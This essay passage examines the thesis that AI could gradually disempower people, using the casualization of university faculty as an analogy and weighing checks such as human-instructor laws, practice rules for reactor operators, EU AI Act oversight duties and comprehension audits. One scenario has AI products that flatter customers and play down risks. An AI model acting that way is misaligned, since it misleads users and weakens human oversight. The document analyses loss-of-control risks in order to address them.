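Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment. They define disempowerment as people permanently losing meaningful influence over civilization's direction, with no realistic way to restore it. A hospital that lets AI read its scans but can replace the system next year falls far short of that definition.

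Voters might protect everyone else. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, answers the thesis by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. By contrast, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the vote never gave Americans much power over private wealth, so expecting democracies to restrain AI companies is "simply delusional". That goes too far, because elected governments have banned child labor and broken up monopolies, though they did so when workers could also strike.

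David Duvenaud, who helped write the original paper, answered the ownership objection in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He said English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. English kings once held supreme power but became figureheads. Human owners of a vast AI economy they didn't understand might be in a similar position. Ordinary people would also have less to fall back on than they do today, when someone who loses their savings can usually get a job.

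The kings are a poor example of gradual drift, because Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II lost his throne after an invasion. The aristocrats fit better, but they mostly became less important without becoming destitute. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth.

He is more convincing on why voting might not be enough. Politicians may promise to keep people in charge of important decisions, then find that they can't keep that promise while other countries automate. Courts could have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might draft and interpret so much law that people could no longer understand their rights without it. Citizens might then need an AI to use the courts.

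Duvenaud thinks the biggest reason for hope is that people will have capable AI advisers of their own. But he doubts that governments would allow an AI that was really good at organizing protests against them.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the thesis. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several competing parts of the world, whose customers preferred products that flattered them and played down the risks. People who objected would use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy would shrink. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less likely than the other dangers.

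### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios lack social mechanisms, the recurring ways in which people and institutions respond to a technology and change its course. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the losses worse but ignore feedback that would slow them, and that people in their account are mostly passive.

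Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on AI. The workers whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Countries will also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government can control both the technology and the public debate about it.

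Jedlička therefore expects outcomes to differ between countries. Some might restrict AI, some might have violent conflict, and some might end up roughly where Kulveit and colleagues fear.

This is a good reason to doubt that the drift would be smooth and worldwide, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in charge. Strikes work because the employer needs the strikers, as Hollywood studios still needed writers in 2023. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would cost the studios much less, so people may have to resist while they are still hard to replace.

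Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a mechanism for how such drift could cost people control. In this account, governments keep moving money and staff from long-term problems to visible crises. An economist who could have forecast a financial collapse spends her time on emergencies or leaves. After enough of these shifts, the government has nobody who can question the AI's recommendations, although elections continue as before.

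In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These estimates deserve little confidence because the equations behind them assume the feedback. The simulation is useful for showing that the scenario is internally consistent, but it can't show how likely the scenario is.

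80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* recommends more work on the problem but calls its likelihood very uncertain. That assessment seems about right for the thesis as a whole.

### What the university case adds

The university record is most useful for testing the claim that people will be safe as long as they keep their formal powers. Professors kept theirs, and no university in the record had to abolish its senate or end tenure to reduce the share of teachers with tenure. Nationally, there were slightly more tenured and tenure-track professors in 2023 than in 2002, but they made up a smaller share of the faculty. This looks like a small version of relative disempowerment, in which a group keeps what it has but matters less as everything around it grows.

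It also suggests a limit to what courts can do. A court can enforce a professor's tenure contract, but that contract doesn't require the university to hire another tenured professor when she retires, so the university can reduce the number of tenured professors without breaking any contract. Voting rights are safer in this respect, because a government can't shrink the electorate by declining to fill vacancies.

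Davidson's account of who loses fits universities better than that of Kulveit and colleagues. Presidents, provosts and trustees kept their authority, and they may have gained some as fewer teachers could safely oppose them. But one point favors Duvenaud, which is that provosts at elite universities didn't control an outcome they had the power to control. They had formal control of the budget and still couldn't say how much of the teaching contingent faculty did.

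The record contains no evidence about the most important step, when institutions stop depending on people. A university that replaced professors with adjuncts still needed just as many human teachers. Adjuncts can vote in elections, join unions and go on strike, and if all of a university's adjuncts walked out, it would have to cancel a large share of its classes. The University of Southern California gave its contingent faculty a say in governance, whatever its motive. When an AI system grades essays, no person gets a vote or bargaining power from doing that work.

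There is little direct evidence that weaker faculty standing led to worse decisions, so even the part of the thesis that universities illustrate needs some caution.

### Casualization and AI compared

The table lists five differences that affect how much we can learn from universities. The last column gives a judgment on the AI case relative to casualization.

| Difference | Casualization | AI substitution | AI case |
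|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tenured and tenure-track share fell 21 points in 36 years | Junior employment at adopting firms fell 9% behind other firms in six quarters | More worrying |
| Cost trend | Teachers leave if pay falls too far | Cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year | More worrying |
| Quality of the substitute | Similar teaching, less work for the institution | Sometimes better than people, but many users share the same errors | Mixed |
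| Visibility | Inconsistent job titles hid the total | Software leaves bills and logs, but a job nobody advertised leaves no record | Slightly less worrying |
| Reversibility | Trained candidates were still available | Fewer beginners may get trained | More worrying |

Tenure slowed casualization because a university usually had to wait for a professor to retire or leave. Most private employers have no such restriction, although the evidence so far shows them hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years. That would leave less time to notice a mistake and pass a law.

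One advantage of fast change is that people tend to notice it, whereas a decline of 0.6 percentage points a year doesn't provoke mass protest. Davidson thinks people could understand and deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, with AI's help, and should therefore leave most of the work until then. The university case is a reason to be skeptical, because administrators had decades to respond and many knew what was happening, but the decline continued.

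The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. If adjunct pay fell 13-fold a year, the median starting rate of $3,121 a course would be about $240 after one year and $18 after two, and teachers would quit long before it fell that far.

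Falling AI prices matter more for tasks where AI still costs more than a person than for tasks it already does cheaply. If a task costs $100 with a person and $10 with AI, a 13-fold price cut raises the saving only from $90 to about $99. If the same task costs $1,000 with AI, the cut brings it down to about $77 and gives the employer a reason to switch for the first time. A good benchmark score doesn't show that AI can finish the job, and employers also have to pay for supervision and for connecting AI to their other software. But each fall in price brings more tasks within range and makes going back to people look more expensive by comparison. It also makes AI checking cheaper, which could offset some of the harm if the checks are good.

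When AI replaces people, the work suffers less if the AI is good. Radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, so a hospital that uses AI well may have safer patients. But customer complaints about poor work can lead managers to bring people back, and AI that is good enough to avoid complaints removes that limit on replacing people.

AI errors are also less independent than human ones. A thousand adjuncts will each make slightly different mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models connected to their own software. A flaw in one company's model could therefore cause the same failure in many businesses on the same day.

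Keeping a person on the team may not fully solve this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, warns that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. A person who mostly approves an AI's suggestions may not contribute their own judgment, as an adjunct still does in the classroom despite having less job security than a professor.

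The shift to AI is more visible than casualization was. Companies can see what they spend on AI more easily than universities could count adjuncts, whose job titles varied between departments. The public is also paying more attention to AI than it did to casualization, which few people outside universities ever noticed. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and union contracts that restrict AI.

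Visibility makes the AI case only slightly less worrying. Posts that managers never request are much harder to see. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy could grow quickly while people lose influence over it, so the usual statistics would look good. And if many university leaders knew that tenure was declining and let it continue, better information about AI may not change much either.

Universities that wanted to reverse casualization could find people to hire as permanent professors. By Bousquet's figures, there were several candidates for every academic job, so the main obstacle was cost. Western Michigan University gave tenurable positions to specialists it already employed. Casualization was hard on these people, but it kept many of them in the profession, so a lecturer who has taught statistics for ten years can take a permanent job teaching it next fall.

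Having trained candidates was probably necessary for rebuilding a faculty, but it wasn't enough. California's community colleges had plenty of part-timers but not the money to create enough full-time posts. None of the universities in the record tried to rebuild its faculty without trained candidates, so these cases can't show how long that would take. Searching for a professor took one to two years, and training one from the start takes far longer.

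An employer that uses AI instead of beginners could face that problem. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop investing in skills because they expect AI to replace them. The supply of experts could then fall before AI can do their work. Duvenaud goes further and expects investors to ask why they should fund training for people at all, including through universities.

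Replacing people with AI would be easier to reverse in some ways. A company can cancel a software contract much faster than a university can end a tenured appointment, and AI may turn out to be a good teacher. A twenty-year shortage of experts also would not meet Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, since people could still train replacements. Competition may be the harder problem. A university that rebuilds its permanent faculty usually survives despite having higher costs than its rivals, but a company that brings back human staff might not survive if its competitors keep using AI at a tiny fraction of the price. Kulveit and colleagues think that countries could face the same pressure.

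## Which checks could work for AI?

The most promising checks make people practice a skill regularly and then test whether they still have it. The United States already requires this of nuclear reactor operators. Laws in California and Illinois require a qualified human for every community college course, but one instructor could probably satisfy the requirement for many classes while AI did most of the teaching. Most other checks on AI substitution are still proposals.

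Checks on casualization worked better when they limited the cheap option, were enforced by someone outside the department, and counted the work done instead of relying on job titles. The table rates AI rules and proposals on those three criteria. The ratings are judgments based mainly on the wording of each one, because there is little evidence of how well any of them works.

| Check | Status | Limits the cheap option? | Outside enforcer? | Measures the work or skill? |
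|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-instructor laws | In force | Only full replacement | Unclear | No |
| Federal rule on online teaching | In force | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Practice rule for reactor operators | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practice rule for airline pilots | In force | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| EU AI Act oversight duties | Enacted | Partly | Yes | No |
| Count of roles and review hours | Proposed | No | No | Yes |
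| Approval before closing a vacancy | Proposed | Yes | Depends who approves | Partly |
| Faculty consent to AI purchases | Proposed | Partly | Yes | No |
| Charge for lost capacity | Proposed | Yes | Depends who sets it | If priced correctly |
| Liability pledges | Theory | Partly | Clients and courts | Indirectly |
| Tests of unaided detection | Proposed for AI | With a minimum score | Depends who tests | Yes |
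| Comprehension audits | Proposed | Yes | If auditors are independent | Yes |

### Laws that require a human teacher

In 2024, the California legislator Sabrina Cervantes introduced a bill to restrict what AI could do in community colleges. The original text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2370* (2024), would have barred colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching students or regularly interacting with them. It would have allowed AI only as a "peripheral tool" for work such as course development, assessment and tutoring. The version that became law that July is a single sentence requiring the instructor of record, who is officially responsible for a course, to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications.

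Cervantes has since extended the requirement twice. According to CalMatters' *SB 241* (2025), it now covers community college librarians, counselors, administrators and several other jobs, though staff can still use AI tools. A similar law for the California State University system passed on August 27, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 928* (2026).

Illinois has a comparable law for community colleges, *Public Act 104-0201*, in force since January 2026. It requires the faculty member who teaches a course to be a qualified individual and prohibits a course from using AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of that person.

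Suppose a college has 20 sections of introductory statistics with 30 students each. If a full-time instructor teaches five sections, that is work for four people. The college instead makes one qualified statistician the instructor of record for all 20 sections and leaves most of the lectures, tutoring and grading to AI. This would appear to comply with California's law, because the law doesn't specify how much the instructor must teach or how many sections she can have. It would probably comply with Illinois's law too if she gave some of the instruction herself. She would have 600 students, so a 40-hour week would allow four minutes for each.

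A court might interpret the laws more strictly, especially the Illinois requirement about who "teaches" a course. But FACCC, the faculty association that sponsored the first California bill, acknowledged in its journal that the law doesn't cover AI grading or tutoring. Three of the four statistics jobs could therefore disappear even though the law was meant to protect them.

A federal rule goes further for online courses, allowing students to get federal aid only if their courses include "regular and substantive interaction" with a qualified instructor. WCET's *Teaching in a Jetsons World* (2024) explains that interaction with AI does not count. Substantive interaction must include at least two of several kinds of work, such as direct teaching, feedback on assignments and answering questions about the content. The college must also monitor students' progress and make sure an instructor promptly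 helps those who need it. A college that breaks the rule can face large fines, have to repay student aid or, in egregious cases, lose access to it.

The federal rule sets no maximum number of sections either, but it would limit them indirectly. If a tenth of the 600 statistics students needed half an hour of help in a given week, the instructor would spend 30 hours helping them. With 2,000 students, she would spend 100. However, regular interaction partly means giving students the opportunity to interact, so a weekly question session that few people attend might meet much of the requirement.

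The federal rule may also get weaker. Third Way's *Aiming for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation* warned that the Department of Education might blur the line between online courses and self-paced courses with no interaction. The department has separately proposed new rules for accreditors, which Cheryl Dowd of WCET describes as an attempt to reduce prescriptive requirements. The department hoped to finish these rules by November 1, 2026, so that most could take effect in July 2027. Accreditors decide who qualifies as an instructor, so looser accreditation standards could weaken the interaction rule even if its wording stayed the same.

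Some older limits on adjuncts might even encourage colleges to replace them with AI. Suppose a California district has 200 full-time teachers and part-timers who do the work of another 200. If AI took over two-thirds of the part-timers' work, and full-time teachers became the instructors of record for those classes, the full-time share would rise from 50% to 75%. The district would reach the state's goal without hiring any more professors. Pennsylvania's cap on temporary faculty would become easier to meet in the same way.

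The laws requiring human instructors have so far had little to prevent. When California Senate staff analyzed the 2024 bill, they knew of no community college that had replaced faculty with AI, and *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (Zinshteyn, 2026) found few attempts to do so at California State University. The laws may have passed easily because no college had to give up a saving it was already making. The state Assembly approved the first bill by 73 votes to 0. A limit on students per instructor would probably meet more resistance, but it would also protect more of the teaching.

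### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

US reactor operators must keep doing the job to keep an active license, even if they passed the exam years ago. eCFR's *Title 10* requires operators at power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time worker's quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming their duties.

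Operators also take an operating test every year and a written exam as part of a retraining program that lasts no more than two years. The standard program includes emergencies most of them will never face. They practice some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as failure of an automatic control system. They can do much of this practice on a simulator. The plant must keep the exam answers and test results, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can run the tests itself.

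Airline pilots have a simpler practice rule. They need at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, according to Gan and Gan. This keeps pilots familiar with the plane, but it doesn't ensure that they fly much by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has estimated that automation is in use for 90% of flight time.

That estimate appears in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that followed several accidents involving automated planes. The auditors concluded that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. In January 2013, the FAA had encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying, but three years later it had not checked whether they had. FAA inspectors also told the auditors they did not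 know how to assess whether pilots were monitoring the aircraft properly, beyond listening to what the pilots called out to each other.

The audit cites a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet FAA standards. Their average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns. If these pilots met the 90-day requirement, it was not enough to keep their manual skills up to standard. But the audit is nearly eleven years old, and airlines had until 2019 to comply with a new rule on manual flying and monitoring, so practice may have improved since.

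The nuclear rule is the better model for AI because it requires both practice and proof of skill. A hospital could require radiologists to read a set of scans without AI every quarter and pass an annual test. It could use old scans with known results, so that no patient would get a worse reading because a doctor was practicing.

Practice of this kind may become more important as AI improves. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models a workplace in which people learn only when the AI fails and they are working through the case themselves. As failures become rarer, people have to work through a larger share of cases to maintain the same skill. Bauer estimates this share at 75% for software development, with a failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%. An employer that had to handle 92% of cases by hand would save little by using AI.

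These percentages are too pessimistic if people can learn from cases that the AI gets right. They also leave out simulators, which can create as many failures as a trainer wants. Reactor operators, for example, can practice handling a loss of coolant without waiting for a real one.

Nuclear plants have advantages that most users of AI lack. They employ a limited number of operators, have a single safety regulator and can list many of the likely emergencies in advance. An insurance company, by contrast, may not know what its AI's next serious mistake will look like. The evidence for practice rules is also incomplete. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the record from aviation and nuclear power doesn't isolate the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to catch errors.

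### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not require them to practice. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

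Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how these people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify that they could cope if part of the system were unavailable. A bank could put an experienced loan officer in charge of its AI and keep a record of her training. After ten years in the job, she would still have the authority to reject the AI's recommendations, but she might no longer be able to tell which ones were bad.

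A reviewer might also be too busy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, human review can exist in name only. A loan officer with ninety seconds for each file has little chance of finding an error, however skilled she is.

Regulators could strengthen the duty by interpreting "necessary competence" as competence a person has recently demonstrated without AI. That would bring the duty closer to the nuclear rule and let inspectors check a test result instead of a job description and an old training certificate.

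### Checks on the budget decision

An organization could also try to catch the loss of oversight earlier, when a manager decides what to do with a vacancy. It would first need a count of roles and review hours across all its departments, which many university leaders lacked when their faculty was changing. Job titles would not be enough, because a "senior analyst" may no longer produce or check anything without AI.

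Gan and Gan describe earlier research that sorted 19,265 work tasks from a federal database of occupations into execution (producing a first version) and evaluation (judging whether that version is correct and fit for use). An employer could use this division to record which tasks of each kind people still do, how many hours they spend on them and what feedback they get. These records would show whether staff still have the chance to learn, but not whether they have learned anything.

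The university record suggests that leaders can have such a count and ignore it. A stronger rule would require approval to close a post as well as to open one. In the registrar's office that fell from eight people to seven, AI could still cover the work for a few months, but the eighth post would stay in the budget until someone outside the office agreed that the remaining seven could handle the checking. Whoever wanted to remove the post would have to justify doing so, instead of the registrar having to argue for getting it back.

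This proposal is an untested inference from the university record. Much would depend on who gave the approval. A finance chief who needs to cut the budget has a strong incentive to agree that seven people are enough. A union would have the opposite bias. An independent reviewer with data on error rates would be better than either, but would cost money and take time.

Faculty could instead have a say when the university buys AI. AAUP's *New Report Calls for Faculty Control in AI Decisions* argues that signing technology contracts without meaningful consultation violates shared governance. *How to navigate AI adoption* (McLean, 2026) describes waves of student protests against AI on campuses, so faculty are not the only ones who want a say.

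California State University's contract with OpenAI shows why faculty want their consent to be required and why requiring it might achieve little. According to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026), the university agreed in February 2025 to pay OpenAI $16.9 million for ChatGPT across its campuses. Cervantes says the university did this without the faculty's consent. In May 2026, the university extended the contract for three years at $13 million a year.

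The contract's $13 million a year is only about $450 for each of the 29,000 professors, lecturers and other employees the faculty union represents. The same money could employ roughly 100 full-time teachers at the $131,000 that California's auditors cited for community colleges, or between four and five on each of the university's 22 campuses. So the contract itself can't have displaced many people. If it eventually does, it will be because departments use the software to manage with fewer staff. Consent to the purchase would not cover those decisions unless the agreement said so. A union could ask for a clause that protects vacancies or limits how many students one instructor can have.

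An employer could also charge a department for the capacity it removes, much like the tax on automated tasks. Gan and Gan mention a protocol by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues that puts a price on lost tacit knowledge and on the organization's reduced ability to cope with trouble. When those costs are high enough, the protocol can recommend keeping a role that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor automating. But the price is a guess, and the managers who want the saving often know the most about what the role contributes, so they could easily understate the loss.

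### Making firms pay for missed errors

Liability puts pressure on employers without requiring anyone to approve each decision. A company that must pay for the errors it misses has a reason to keep people who can catch them. In Gan and Gan's model, if the AI checker is down 20% of the time, an organization starts investing in human skill once it bears about 6% of the harm from errors, or about 3% if failures tend to last. Light liability could therefore preserve some skill, although probably much less than the public would want.

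Bauer argues that liability could also help clients tell which firms still have skilled people. When AI drafts every engineering report, all the reports look good, so a client can't tell which firms would notice a mistake. But a promise to pay for mistakes costs less for a firm whose staff can catch them. If one firm offers a generous guarantee and another refuses, the client learns something about each firm's staff.

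Contract law limits how well this can work. Suppose an error would cost a client $100,000, but the client could prove the firm was at fault only half the time. The firm would have to promise $200,000 for the client to expect full compensation. Bauer assumes that American courts would not enforce agreed damages above the actual loss, since they would regard the extra as a penalty. He looked at five occupations in Britain and the United States and found that large enough guarantees were possible only in British software development and British auditing. Elsewhere, firms might do better to keep detailed logs that make fault easier to prove.

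Bauer runs a compliance firm, and his results come from a model rather than from real guarantees. A more basic problem is that a lawsuit requires someone who has suffered a loss. A client can sue over a missed crack in a bridge, but nobody can sue because a profession trained too few engineers twenty years earlier.

### Testing people without AI

An organization could set a minimum for unaided error detection instead of relying on practice hours or liability. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors whenever the AI checker is unavailable. The organizations with weak and medium checkers already keep enough skill to meet this requirement, so it adds nothing to their costs. The one with the strong checker would need about five times as much skill as it would otherwise keep, and its total cost of errors and training would rise by about 15%.

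A cheaper emergency measure is for reviewers at the organization with the strong checker to flag work more readily. They would then catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, up from 21.5%. But they would also wrongly flag 200 of every 1,000 sound items, up from 50, and somebody would have to check all of those again, so this might work for a week but not for months.

Detection tests work best when there is a known error to find. In AI research, the bigger danger may be that nobody fully understands what the AI has built. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question staff about their work, as in a thesis defense. The auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and the people responsible would explain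 it without help from AI.

The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed. Good familiarity with the findings and analysis would be enough. They would not have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully understands that. Team members could divide the knowledge among themselves, as long as somebody understood each key part.

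If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release work and might have to withdraw earlier releases. Staff could appeal a failing grade.

Without these consequences, a company could treat the audit as one more report. They also discourage engineers from approving AI-written code without reading it, because doing so saves time now but risks stopping the project later. If auditors chose 5% of contributions at random, a team that did not understand its last 20 contributions would have about a 64% chance of having at least one of them audited.

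Bodkin and colleagues found no published system for overseeing advanced AI that requires staff to show they understand the work before development continues. They have evidence that human review is declining. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while reviewers write fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. They also quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

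Fewer comments could also mean that the code needs less correction, so they are weak evidence of lost understanding. An engineer may explain a design well in the audit and still have missed a subtle bug in it, and teams might rehearse answers that an AI prepared. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to adopt the audits, with independent auditors embedded in their offices. A company that adopted them voluntarily could drop them when a competitor got ahead.

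### The case against these checks

Some of these rules could protect jobs without making anyone safer. A professor whose name appears on 20 AI-taught sections adds to the college's costs, but with four minutes a week for each student, she may catch few mistakes that the AI would have missed. Unions sponsored or supported all three California laws, and protecting jobs was one of their stated aims. That aim is legitimate, but a legislature that protects jobs should not assume it has also protected students.

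Strict rules could also delay tools that work better than people. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. At the trial's detection rates, a law that let only pairs of radiologists read scans would leave about 67 more cancers undetected at screening for every 1,000 women with breast cancer. The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says* reports that critics of the Illinois law on college teaching similarly thought it would hold back innovation, and that State Representative Paul Jacobs considered it too vague to work.

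Even a well-designed test of skill may cost more than it is worth. For Gan and Gan's organization with the strong checker, letting skill decline was already the cheapest choice. The extra 15% is therefore wasteful unless errors during failures do extra harm or some of the harm falls on other people. Both conditions seem likely for a power grid or a hospital, but neither seems likely for a company that uses AI to write product descriptions, which could wait for the system to come back.

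Cost also makes voluntary checks hard to sustain. A firm that sets aside a ninth of its reviewers' time for practice will have higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Reactor operators keep their skills partly because every plant has to follow the same rule. Regulators could set a similar rule for people who check AI in dangerous work, without applying it to most other uses of AI.

### Protecting skill instead of headcount

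Suppose an insurer has ten people who review 300 claims a day, 20 of which contain a serious error, and AI now recommends a decision on each claim. A headcount rule might require the insurer to keep ten reviewers. It could comply even if all ten approved the AI's recommendations and gradually forgot how to assess a claim. If the share of errors they could catch without AI fell to 21.5%, as in Gan and Gan's example, they would catch about four of the 20 errors on the day the AI failed.

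A rule aimed at capacity would instead require the insurer to show that its staff could review 300 claims a day without AI and catch at least half of the errors. If a well-practiced reviewer can handle 40 claims a day, the insurer would need eight. They would catch ten errors instead of four, and it would save two salaries, minus the cost of practice.

The capacity rule can cost more than the headcount rule. If AI helped the insurer double its business to 600 claims a day, the capacity rule would require 15 skilled reviewers, while the headcount rule would still require ten. AI companies whose engineers review far more code than before are in a similar situation.

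A capacity rule would do less for the two reviewers who lost their jobs. It would also do little to address fears of gradual disempowerment, because people get bargaining power from being needed in large numbers as well as from being good at catching errors. Eight excellent reviewers could protect policyholders without giving workers in general any more influence. Governments that want to protect workers' influence would need other policies.

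The insurer could also pass the test every year until its reviewers retired. If careers last about 30 years, a team of eight needs a new expert roughly every four years, and each has to start as a beginner. The insurer would probably rather hire experts from its rivals than train its own, so a capacity rule would also have to count trainees across the whole profession.
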